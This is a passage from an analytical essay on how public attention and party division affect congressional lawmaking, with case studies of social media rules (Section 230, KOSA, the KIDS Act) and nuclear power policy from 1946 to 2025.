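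If attention has no effect on the parties, and the chance of finding the votes stays at 0.7, the bill has about an 84% chance of passing overall, and its best session is the last. In that case, sponsors should seek as much publicity as they can get. Whether attention helps the bill therefore depends on whether it makes the parties take sides, and how quickly. A focusing event that raised the chance of floor time to 0.9 before the parties had taken sides would give the bill a 63% chance of passing in a single session.

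Even if attention does cause partisan coding, keeping the bill obscure may not improve its chances. A bill that stayed at the first session's values would have about a 28% chance of passing over the four sessions. But if an obscure bill had a 20% chance of floor time each session instead of 10%, its overall chance would be about 50%, the same as with publicity. Sponsors who can attach their text to a must-pass bill may therefore lose little by avoiding publicity, while sponsors who can't do this need public attention more.

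The model leaves out a party large enough to pass bills alone. Partisan coding may help such a party by uniting its members, as perhaps happened with the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but attention can still be a problem. In the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, John Lovett, a political scientist at Wake Forest University, argues that reporters covering a big story look beyond party leaders for people to quote, which makes it harder for leaders to bring everyone back together. He uses the Republicans' 2017 attempt to repeal the act as an example. Republicans held both chambers and agreed on repeal, but not on how to do it. Heavy coverage gave moderates and conservatives a platform for rival versions, and the bill failed in the Senate.

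The model also treats floor time and votes as independent, although leaders usually schedule bills they expect to pass. And it assumes that attention keeps rising, while Downs would expect it to fall. A fall in attention could leave a bill worse off than before anyone noticed it, because the divide may remain, as the divide over race did in the 1970s.

### Does attention cause the parties to divide?

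Conflict also attracts attention, so the effect of attention on conflict is hard to isolate. Mary Layton Atkinson, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, compared coverage of important laws for her book *Combative Politics*. She told the Niskanen Center that laws passed by slim majorities received five times as much coverage as those with overwhelming support from both parties. Reporters look for controversy, so famous bills would be more partisan than obscure ones even if publicity had no effect on votes. The examples that Yglesias and Bazelon give cannot rule out this explanation.

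Atkinson's experiments show that the tone of coverage can reduce support for a bill. Participants read about a Democratic plan to increase school funding, with the same Republican objections in every version. Some read that the debate was a partisan brawl, and others that lawmakers were working towards a compromise. People who read about a brawl were more likely to think that the lawmaking process was broken, and many turned against the plan even if they liked what was in it. This happened among supporters of both parties, so the effect is separate from the harm publicity does by linking a bill to one party, and the bill may lose support on its own side too.

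Attention may also harden opinions without any cue from a politician. Schneider-Strawczynski and Valette (2025), in *Media Coverage of Immigration and the Polarization of Attitudes*, followed the same French television viewers from 2013 to 2017. When viewers' preferred channel covered immigration more, moderate viewers became more likely to hold extremely positive or extremely negative views. The coverage seems to have made viewers think about immigration more, and according to the working-paper version, this amplified their existing leanings. In a case study of one law where media influence seemed especially likely, Melenhorst (2015) similarly found that politicians mostly used the coverage to reinforce positions they already held. If attention works by strengthening existing views, it should divide people less over an unfamiliar technology, at least until they connect it with something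 they already care about.

*The Making of Partisan Issues* (Jochim, 2012), a dissertation that followed six issues in Congress from 1980 to 2004, is the most direct test of how public attention relates to party conflict. It measured attention by the share of Americans who named an issue as the country's most important problem, and recorded how far the public preferred one party to the other on that issue. Conflict rose with attention when the public trusted the parties about equally, but fell with attention when one party was at a clear disadvantage, apparently because losing the argument in front of voters would have hurt that party too much.

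Jochim's estimates imply that each extra percentage point of salience changes the gap between the parties' voting records by 0.41 − 0.03*d* points, where *d* is the size of the disadvantage. By these estimates, salience widens the gap when *d* is below about 14 and narrows it when *d* is higher, though with rounding the threshold could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 16. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Jochim reports that on the most salient issues an 8-point increase in the disadvantage reduces the gap by nearly 30 points, but the published coefficients imply a reduction of only about 4.

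Education is Jochim's main example. In the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish the federal Department of Education. By 1998 the public preferred Democrats on education by 46% to 26%, and by the 2000 election education had become the top-ranked issue. Republicans gave up their opposition to a federal role, and in 2001 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded that role. By 2002 the Democrats' lead had fallen to three points. Adler and Wilkerson make a broader version of this argument in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), attributing much bipartisan lawmaking to voters who hold politicians responsible for the state of the country.

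Unlike Lee, Jochim found no significant effect of presidential attention on party conflict. But Jochim had only 89 observations, far fewer than Lee, so this is not strong evidence that presidents have no effect. Jochim also measured public concern rather than press coverage, and the two often differ. Their correlation was no stronger than 0.35 on any issue except energy. Wolfe's finding that heavily covered bills pass more slowly is therefore compatible with Jochim's finding that public concern sometimes brings the parties together.

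Voters probably have little reason to trust one party much more than the other on a new technology, and in such cases salience was associated with more conflict. A scandal or accident that voters blamed on one party's opposition to regulation could change that, and publicity might then push that party towards a deal. But Jochim's six issues were large and familiar, such as the economy, defence and crime, whereas few Americans are likely to name a single technology as the country's most important problem.

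## Why has Congress not agreed on general rules for social media?

Social media allows a rough comparison of lawmaking before and after the public began paying close attention. Congress wrote its basic rule for online platforms in 1995 and 1996, when most Americans had never been online. Since 2016, it has tried to write more rules while the public watched closely, but it has enacted only a few narrow ones and no general one.

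### A rule from before the public was watching

The basic rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In May 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability in an earlier case. Christopher Cox, a Republican representative from California, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, thought the Prodigy ruling would punish companies for trying to moderate their sites.

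Their solution bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so the victim of a libel can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the platform. It also protects a platform from liability for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. Fox News recounts that Wyden worried at the time that "censorship could really spoil much of [the internet's] promise".

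Cox and Wyden introduced this as a separate bill on 30 June 1995. According to a timeline by the digital rights group EFF, it went to a subcommittee in July and never came back. On 4 August they offered it as an amendment to a large telecommunications bill, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) points out that no representative spoke against it.

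Legislators were busy with another part of the bill, which set the rules for competition between local and long-distance telephone companies. In that day's Congressional Record (1995), Representative Zoe Lofgren complains that she was "really tired of hearing from" both kinds of company. The same pages reproduce a finding by the campaign group Common Cause that the telecommunications industries had given $39.6 million in political contributions over ten years. Online pornography did have the public's attention that summer, but the Senate responded with a ban on indecent material. Congress enacted a version of the ban alongside Section 230, and the Supreme Court struck down most of the ban in 1997.

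Section 230 passed easily and with little public attention, which fits the "Secret Congress" argument that bills pass more easily when few people notice them. But it reduced the legal risks of a small industry, so no company had much reason to fight it. Its passage is therefore weak evidence that an obscure law imposing new duties on companies would have passed as easily. Section 230 also gave platforms an advantage in every later dispute, because they keep their protection whenever Congress fails to act.

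### Two parties with opposite complaints

After the 2016 election, both parties wanted to change the law. Democrats mostly objected to platforms leaving up material such as foreign propaganda, falsehoods and harassment, while Republicans mostly objected to removals, which they saw as censorship of conservatives. In 2020 Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for the repeal of Section 230.

The two parties proposed conflicting changes to the law. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed that large platforms lose their protection unless they could satisfy a federal agency that they moderated without political bias. In 2021 three Democratic senators proposed removing the protection for paid content and for claims about harassment and civil rights. Sponsors of the bills introduced between 2019 and 2021 often appealed to the law's original purpose. Cox (2020) recalls them arguing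 that the courts and the large platforms had distorted it.

The two parties' complaints are hard to address together in a single bill. Companies will remove more content if they can be sued for what they leave up, and less if they can be sued for what they take down. Each party would therefore see the other's half of a compromise as making its own problem worse.

A Senate majority for reform can fail to produce a law when its members want opposite changes. Suppose 45 senators want platforms to remove more content, 45 want them to remove less, and 10 are content with present law. Ninety senators would then want to change Section 230. But a bill in either direction needs 60 votes and would get at most 55, even with the support of all ten senators who are content with present law, which therefore lies between what Krehbiel calls the pivots.

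In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Many legislators in both parties had attacked Section 230, but the House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The votes show that few legislators were willing to block the defence bill to get Section 230 repealed. They do not measure support for Section 230 itself, since some legislators no doubt cared more about the defence bill than about platforms.

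### Do partisans disagree about facts or about removal?

One possible reason is that Democrats and Republicans cannot agree on what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested this explanation against two others in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. In the summer of 2021, they surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a national panel. Each respondent saw two political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and was told that fact-checkers had found both false. In one headline that suited Republicans, for example, President Biden violated his own mask mandate within hours of signing it.

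If the parties disagree only about facts, most of the gap between them should close once people accept that a headline is false. If people protect falsehoods that help their own side, which the study calls *party promotion*, they should be more lenient towards false headlines that suit their party. If the parties disagree about removal itself, which the study calls a *preference gap*, one party should want more false headlines removed, whichever side they help.

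The preference gap was by far the largest effect. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a false headline 69% of the time, compared with 34% for Republicans. Republicans considered removal censorship 65% of the time, compared with 29% for Democrats. Republicans' support for removal was the same whichever party the headline helped, while Democrats favoured removing 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats. Even so, Democrats were almost twice as willing to remove a false headline that helped their own party as Republicans were to remove any false headline.

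Respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate even after being told they were false, and members of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited them. To account for this, Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who rated the headline as inaccurate, and then using only the eight headlines, out of 18, that both parties judged about equally false. The preference gap barely changed, but Democrats' leniency towards their own side shrank. Their belief that the headline was true accounted for about 62% of this leniency on removal, leaving only about four percentage points of favouritism.

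Other surveys have also found partisan differences over content moderation. Kozyreva, Herzog, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 people about posts denying such things as the Holocaust or climate change. The answers varied with the respondent's politics, but little or not at all with those of the person who posted. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor restrictions on false information, violent content online* (2023) found that Democrats had become much more supportive than Republicans of government restrictions on false information.

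Better fact-checking would therefore probably not have produced a bill. Something else might have, depending on the source of the preference gap, but the experiment cannot show whether the gap comes from deep values or from party leaders' cues. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. That makes loyalty to party leaders a plausible cause, and leaders might also be able to reverse the views they have taught. The headlines were also all political attacks on the other party's politicians. People who disagree about removing those may well agree about other kinds of harm.

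### What did pass

Congress did pass laws when it could avoid deciding which opinions platforms should remove. The table compares them with the two main child-safety bills, which are broader.

| Measure | House | Senate | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA (2018) | 388–25 | 97–2 | Websites that facilitate sex trafficking | Law |
| TikTok divestiture (2024) | 360–58, in a package | 79–18, in a package | Apps under the control of foreign adversaries | Law |
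| Take It Down Act (2025) | 409–2 | No recorded vote | Intimate images published without consent | Law |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | No vote | 91–3 | Many kinds of harm to minors | Died |
| KIDS Act (2026) | 267–117 | No vote by mid-November | Many kinds of harm to minors | Unresolved |

FOSTA narrowed Section 230 so that states and victims could take action against websites involved in sex trafficking. The House passed it on 27 February 2018 (Voteview, *115th Congress > House > Vote 798*, 2018). Republicans voted 214 to 14 in favour and Democrats 174 to 11, which is 94% of each (ProPublica, *House Vote 91*). The Senate passed it on 21 March (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Roll Call Vote on passage of HR 1865 SESTA/FOSTA*, 2018), four days after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Intense attention to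 social media therefore did not divide the parties on everything.

The TikTok law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the American market. The House first passed the measure as a standalone bill in March 2024, by 352 to 65, but the Senate did not take it up. House leaders then put a revised version into a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which became law in April.

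The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. President Trump and his wife Melania campaigned for it. The only two votes against it in the House came from Republicans, although Lee's findings on presidential endorsements suggest that the campaign should have reduced Democratic support.

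Of the three laws, only the TikTok law concerned China and needed to be attached to a must-pass bill. Protecting children was a large part of the case for FOSTA and some of the case for the Take It Down Act. A narrow target is the only feature on this list that all three laws share.

A narrow target is not enough to get a bill through Congress, though. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated intimate images of themselves. The bill is about as narrow as the Take It Down Act and covers nearly the same subject, but the House had still not taken it up by mid-November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

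The large American platforms also did not unite against any of the three laws. Their main trade association came to support the Senate's version of FOSTA in late 2017, after changes to the text. Meta supported the Take It Down Act. TikTok fought hard against the law that targeted it, but it was a competitor of the American companies. Three laws are too few to show whether they passed because they were narrow or because the industry could accept them.

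### The Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has come closest to a general rule with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced in 2022. The bill would place a *duty of care* on platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

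On 25 July 2024, the Senate voted 86 to 1 to end debate, far above the 60 votes needed (Senate Press Gallery, 2024). Five days later, it passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) together with a children's privacy bill by 91 to 3 (Melero, 2024). Before the vote, Blumenthal told the Senate that Congress had held dozens of hearings and that there was already "broad agreement" on the need for safeguards (Congressional Record, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024).

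Opposition also crossed party lines. The three who voted no were the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and the Democrat Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230. Millar and Marshall report that the three feared censorship and broad duties to prevent unspecified harms. Outside Congress, some on the left expected conservative officials to use the bill against material for gay and transgender teenagers, and some on the right expected platforms to suppress conservative views. The earlier dispute over what content platforms should remove had partly returned, even in a bill about children.

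Warburton and Godoy (2024) noted in *US Senate passes major online child safety reforms, House fate unclear*, right after the Senate vote, that the bills still had to pass the Republican-controlled House. The House never voted on them. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the aim but had concerns about the details, and KOSA lapsed when that Congress ended.

The parties initially split over the next attempt, but then mostly agreed. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined twelve bills into the KIDS Act and approved it on a party-line vote. In June the Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on changes that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed the revised bill on 29 June under a fast-track procedure,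 with 11 more votes than the required two-thirds.

The House passed the compromise, but it faced opposition in the Senate. The House bill requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, whereas KOSA imposes the duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the weaker standard would protect companies in the lawsuits they were already facing. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) quotes Blumenthal calling the revised text "dead in the Senate" a week before the House passed it. Blackburn, a Republican, also opposed it.

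The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The committee advanced three other proposals that day, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a House package that several senators considered "toothless". Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported no consensus in October, when one House Republican, Erin Houchin, still wanted to add a minimum age for social media.

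By mid-November, supporters of online safety laws were hoping to use the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp reports that the Senate's version includes a measure by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin that would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms. This is another narrow proposal attached to a must-pass bill. KOSA and the KIDS Act will both expire in early January 2027 unless the two chambers agree on a text first.

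The main dispute was between the House and the Senate over how strict the law should be. Party division explains little of the failure to agree, because Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026 and both bills had support from both parties.

### States and courts step in

A state controlled by one party can pass laws that would stall in Congress, and several did. In 2021, Republican-controlled Florida restricted platforms from banning political candidates, and Republican-controlled Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In 2022, Democratic-controlled California required platforms to report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation.

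Neither side's state laws fared well in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But a majority of the justices wrote that a platform's choices about which posts to show and how to arrange them are generally protected expression, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. Two months later, an appeals court found that California's reporting rules on hate speech and disinformation probably violated the First Amendment, and the state later agreed not to enforce them. Congress would have faced the same constitutional limits, so party division may have blocked some laws that courts would have struck down anyway.

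Republican-led and Democratic-led states also passed child-safety laws, with requirements such as safer design, age checks or parental consent. The trade group NetChoice persuaded judges to block many of them. The Supreme Court was somewhat more favourable to the states in 2025. In June it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. In August it let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

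The largest changes in 2026 came through lawsuits over product design. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico accepted that addictive design can cause harm, as Casey Newton (2026) describes in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, a column in the newsletter Platformer. This argument gets around Section 230 because it concerns the company's own product and not what users post. State attorneys general also won a settlement worth roughly $17 billion from Meta, along with some of the time limits and notification curfews for teenagers that Congress had failed to pass.

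Some legislators have similarly shifted their focus from posts to platform design. WFMD quotes Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who wants to change Section 230, as saying that the First Amendment "doesn't protect an algorithm". That is doubtful as a general statement after *Moody*, though the majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The argument has a political advantage because it doesn't require Republicans and Democrats to agree on which opinions should stay up.

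### Lobbying, House leaders and the First Amendment

In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026), Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, blames the industry's money and access, and both parties' readiness to give in to it. She argues that the companies' warnings that regulation would hurt the economy, national security and innovation persuade both Republicans and Democrats. A strength of this explanation is that it also covers child safety, where the parties mostly agreed. It is also plausible because a company that wants no law only has to stop a bill at one stage.

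There is less direct evidence. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, after a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in March 2026. The meeting proves that Meta had access but not that it had influence, and a Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously less than five months later. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* alleges that Meta was trying to gut the bill from the inside. The group campaigns against the large technology companies, so its account needs some caution. But the lawsuits do give companies a new reason to want a federal law, if it is weak enough to help them in court.

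The immediate cause of KOSA's failure in 2024 was that House leaders never scheduled a vote, but their reasons are less clear. Johnson said he objected to the bill's details, and lobbying, free-speech concerns or the views of his own members could all have contributed to his objections.

The First Amendment probably matters more than one could tell from the voting record. Few federal bills got far enough for a court to strike them down, but the amendment shaped what legislators thought they could write. It also helps explain why narrow laws did better. Courts have long allowed more regulation of sex trafficking than of political opinion, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, treating it as a response to Chinese control of Americans' data. The First Amendment cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not have stopped a comprehensive federal privacy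 law, and Congress has not passed one either.

Party division best explains why Congress has not agreed on what platforms should remove, since the two parties wanted opposite things. It is a poor explanation for the failure to agree on child safety, which must result from some mixture of the other causes.

### Newton's warning about AI

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic, published his column two days after the November 2026 midterms. He argues that Congress could handle AI the way it handled social media. He writes that Congress spent about four years, beginning in 2018, being "performatively furious" at social media companies. It questioned Zuckerberg, heard from the whistleblower Frances Haugen and produced a 450-page report on competition. By Newton's count, the only result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced.

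That count is too harsh, since it leaves out FOSTA and the Take It Down Act. He is right about enforcement, though. Although the Senate had passed the TikTok law 79 to 18, Trump repeatedly postponed the ban while his administration arranged a deal for the app's American business.

Newton thinks the biggest mistake was the lack of a coherent goal. Legislators treated "regulating social media" as one task, although scam advertisements, bullying, privacy and election lies each needed a separate solution. He sees the same confusion over what "safe" AI would mean. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his other two warnings. The first is that Democrats have no fallback plan, although their new majority cannot overcome a filibuster or a veto on its own and the industry will probably seek preemption of state laws. The second is that the people who want AI rules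 work separately, and local opponents of data centres, parents of children harmed by chatbots and AI safety groups seldom talk to one another.

The lack of a shared goal explains the fight over Section 230 well but KOSA less so, because the House and Senate broadly agreed on KOSA's goal and still could not settle on a legal standard. Bringing advocates together might not have helped much, since many parents' groups already backed the same bill. KOSA has already taken more than four years, and Newton also thinks Congress has far less time to regulate AI than it had with social media, because most industry leaders expect hugely powerful AI systems within two years.

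## Did party division stall nuclear power?

Nuclear power has a much longer record than social media, long enough to show the parties dividing over a technology and later, to some extent, agreeing again. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, before the parties' platforms clearly divided and four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant, in March 1979. These dates do not fit the usual story, repeated in the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025), that the accident turned Americans against reactors and ended their construction. They also do not fit a partisan version, which adds that Democrats then opposed reactors, Republicans defended them, and the disagreement prevented any recovery. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), put more of the blame on activists and the mass media,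 who they thought had taken decisions away from experts.

### A committee with little outside scrutiny

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, when interest in atomic energy was very high. The main dispute, over whether control should be military or civilian, did not follow party lines. Democrats sponsored both the War Department's bill and Senator Brien McMahon's civilian alternative, and McMahon had help from Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican. McMahon's bill passed the House by 256 to 79. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the nuclear programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission.

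The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which considered the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence, explains how the committee became so powerful. It had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. It handled all bills on atomic energy and saw secret information that other committees could not. It usually sent the same bill to both chambers, which left them little to negotiate. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) yearly authorisation bills needed a conference to reconcile House and Senate versions, and the committee's own members did the reconciling. The members shared a commitment to developing nuclear power and often pressed the AEC to move faster.

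The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and required the AEC to both promote and regulate the new industry. This time the parties did fight, and Democrats who favoured government-owned power held up the bill in the Senate for nearly two weeks. But they were arguing about who should own the reactors, and many of them wanted the country to build more.

Most of this history fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business does best when the public pays little attention. But the 1946 Act is an exception to the "Secret Congress" argument, because Congress set up the arrangement in full public view.

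### How outsiders got in

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a book on policy change, uses nuclear power as its fullest example of insiders controlling a policy for decades and then losing control. Baumgartner and Jones tracked the issue through press indexes, records of congressional hearings, regulatory data and stock prices. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) summarises their findings. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about safety, which opponents pursued at public hearings on reactor licences. By the 1970s, negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up the subject, and they became more critical. Opponents also turned to other institutions with the power to decide, such as courts and state governments.

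A 1969 law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, an appeals court ruled that the AEC was not complying, and the commission had to change its procedures for virtually every plant that had a licence or was seeking one. That autumn, the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in a speech that it would have to "operate in the glare of publicity" and argue its own case (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*).

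Congress then dismantled the insiders' institutions. In 1974 it passed a law, signed by the Republican president Gerald Ford, that abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Other committees gradually took over parts of the Joint Committee's work, and Congress then abolished that committee too (U.S. Congress, 1977). Party played some part in its abolition, which press reports credited to liberals in the House's Democratic majority who wanted to slow nuclear development. But activists in both parties had accused the committee of serving the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service.

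Attention therefore led to stricter regulation years before any famous accident and without much conflict between the parties. This counts against the idea that publicity soon produces gridlock, but the test is imperfect because much of the change came through courts and agencies, which do not need 60 votes in the Senate.

### When utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, a record. In 1975 and 1976, cancellations exceeded new orders by nine, and utilities cancelled eight more reactors in 1977. They placed their last orders for about thirty years in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

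Slower growth in demand explains much of the stall. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities ordered plants expecting that growth to continue. It then fell to less than half that rate. Utilities also dropped plans for coal plants, which fear of radiation cannot explain. Cost was another problem. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, and high interest rates made every delay expensive, because a utility has to borrow heavily for years before it can sell any of a reactor's power.

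Public attention may have hurt the industry indirectly, through licensing, which added to the delays and costs. Critics had campaigned for many of the new safety and environmental rules that forced builders to change designs during construction. The effect of these rules is hard to separate from that of inexperienced builders attempting ever larger plants. But orders reached their record two years after Calvert Cliffs, so stricter licensing alone did not deter utilities.

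The Three Mile Island accident added to the problems of projects already in trouble. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. Many plants that utilities had already ordered still opened. Of the 94 reactors operating in 2025, 44 started up in the 1980s, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), and the national total did not peak until 1990, at 111.

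### When the parties took sides

It isn't clear how much the Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls published in the magazine Resources, found that support did not erode. But the Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that supporters of more plants led by 53% to 29% in a Cambridge poll just before the accident, and that opponents became a majority for the first time afterwards. In a Cambridge poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and as many said it had not affected their opinion. Differences in wording and timing may explain part of the conflict.

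People became much less willing to live near a reactor. The polling firm Gallup found that the share who would accept one within five miles fell from 42% in 1976 to 23% in 1986, a period that includes the Chernobyl disaster.

Party leaders were dividing over nuclear power by then. In their 1976 platform, the Democrats wanted to keep dependence on it to a minimum. Nuclear News' *Nuclear power in the Democratic and Republican party platforms* (2024) revisits the 1980 platforms, in which the Democrats proposed to retire reactors in an orderly way as alternatives became available, while the Republicans wanted to speed up their use. An attentive voter could tell the parties apart by 1980, but utilities had already stopped ordering reactors.

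Later disputes did not all follow party lines either. In 1983 a Republican-controlled Senate refused more money for the Clinch River breeder reactor, an expensive government project in Tennessee, after fiscal conservatives joined environmentalists in opposing it.

### Sweden and France

The sociologist James Jasper compared the United States, Sweden and France in *Nuclear Politics* (1990). All three had ambitious plans for nuclear power in the early 1970s but ended up with very different results. Sweden had the most party conflict over nuclear power, yet it finished a programme of 12 reactors and closed none of them until 1999, which suggests that party conflict was not the main obstacle. Sweden's Centre Party campaigned against reactors, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976. His coalition broke up over nuclear power two years later. After a referendum in 1980,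 parliament promised to phase out reactors by 2010.

The French government adopted a huge nuclear programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. The Socialists criticised it in opposition, but after their candidate, François Mitterrand, won the presidency in 1981, he cancelled one bitterly contested plant and continued building most of the others.

Jasper gives more weight to which officials won the argument inside government. Some were enthusiastic about the technology, some weighed its costs against its benefits, and others judged it on moral grounds. In France, the enthusiasts ran a state-owned utility with the government's financial backing. Most American utilities were private companies that had to satisfy investors and state regulators, and they stopped ordering reactors when the plants no longer looked profitable.

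Sweden built reactors despite intense party conflict, and American reactor orders collapsed without such conflict. Three countries are too few to establish whether party division stalled nuclear power, however, and a parliamentary government can pass a programme that would need much broader agreement in Congress.

### Yucca Mountain

Nuclear waste is a better example of gridlock. Congress decided in 1982 that the country needed a permanent underground store, and there still isn't one. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of that year required the Department of Energy to compare several sites. In 1987 Congress directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The other two finalists were in Texas and Washington State, the home states of the House speaker and majority leader. Nevada's delegation was small and had little seniority.

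Nevada politicians of both parties fought the site. After President George W. Bush approved it in 2002, the state's Republican governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed it under the 1982 law. Congress overrode the veto by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, became Senate majority leader in 2007. President Obama, who had promised Nevadans that he would stop the project, moved to withdraw its licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding it.

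Party mattered somewhat. Republicans were almost united in favour in 2002 while Democrats split, and Reid could do more for Nevada because his party held the Senate. But in 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers, the House voted 340 to 72 to restart the process and the Senate never took up the bill. Nevada's Republican senator, Dean Heller, opposed it and faced a difficult election that year. President Trump, whose earlier budgets had requested money for the site, dropped the request in 2020, when he was running for re-election. Nevada would bear most of the risk, so its politicians cared far more about the outcome than the large majorities on the other side did.

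New reactors may face similar local resistance. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46% of Americans want more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area.

### Large majorities for new reactors

Congress has recently passed two laws to help the industry, both with unusually little opposition. The House passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act by 361 to 10 in December 2018, after the Senate approved it without a recorded vote. Trump signed it the following month. The law limited the fees the NRC charges existing plants and required the commission to write rules for new kinds of reactor by the end of 2027.

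The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for companies seeking licences for advanced reactors and set faster timetables for some applications. It also told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Congress passed the act as part of a bill on grants for fire departments, by 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, and President Biden signed it. The act would probably have passed on its own, since the House had passed a separate nuclear bill by 365 to 36 that February.

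Climate change gave Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power. Their 2020 platform endorsed it for the first time since 1972, and Biden made it part of his plan for carbon-free electricity by 2035. His administration offered $6 billion to help keep existing plants open, as Gallup noted in 2022. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 40% of those who favoured more reactors gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason.

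Energy security appealed to both parties, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because American reactors depended partly on Russian fuel. Demand for electricity also began to rise after years of little growth. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) describes technology companies turning to nuclear power because their AI data centres needed more energy than other sources could supply.

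Democrats and Republicans may therefore support the same laws for different reasons, much like the pseudo-consensus that Jacobson and colleagues warn about in the states. Their shared support has at least survived two changes of president. But both laws, like Section 230, gave the industry something it wanted, and Congress would probably find it harder to agree on rules that cost companies money.

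### Voters still divide

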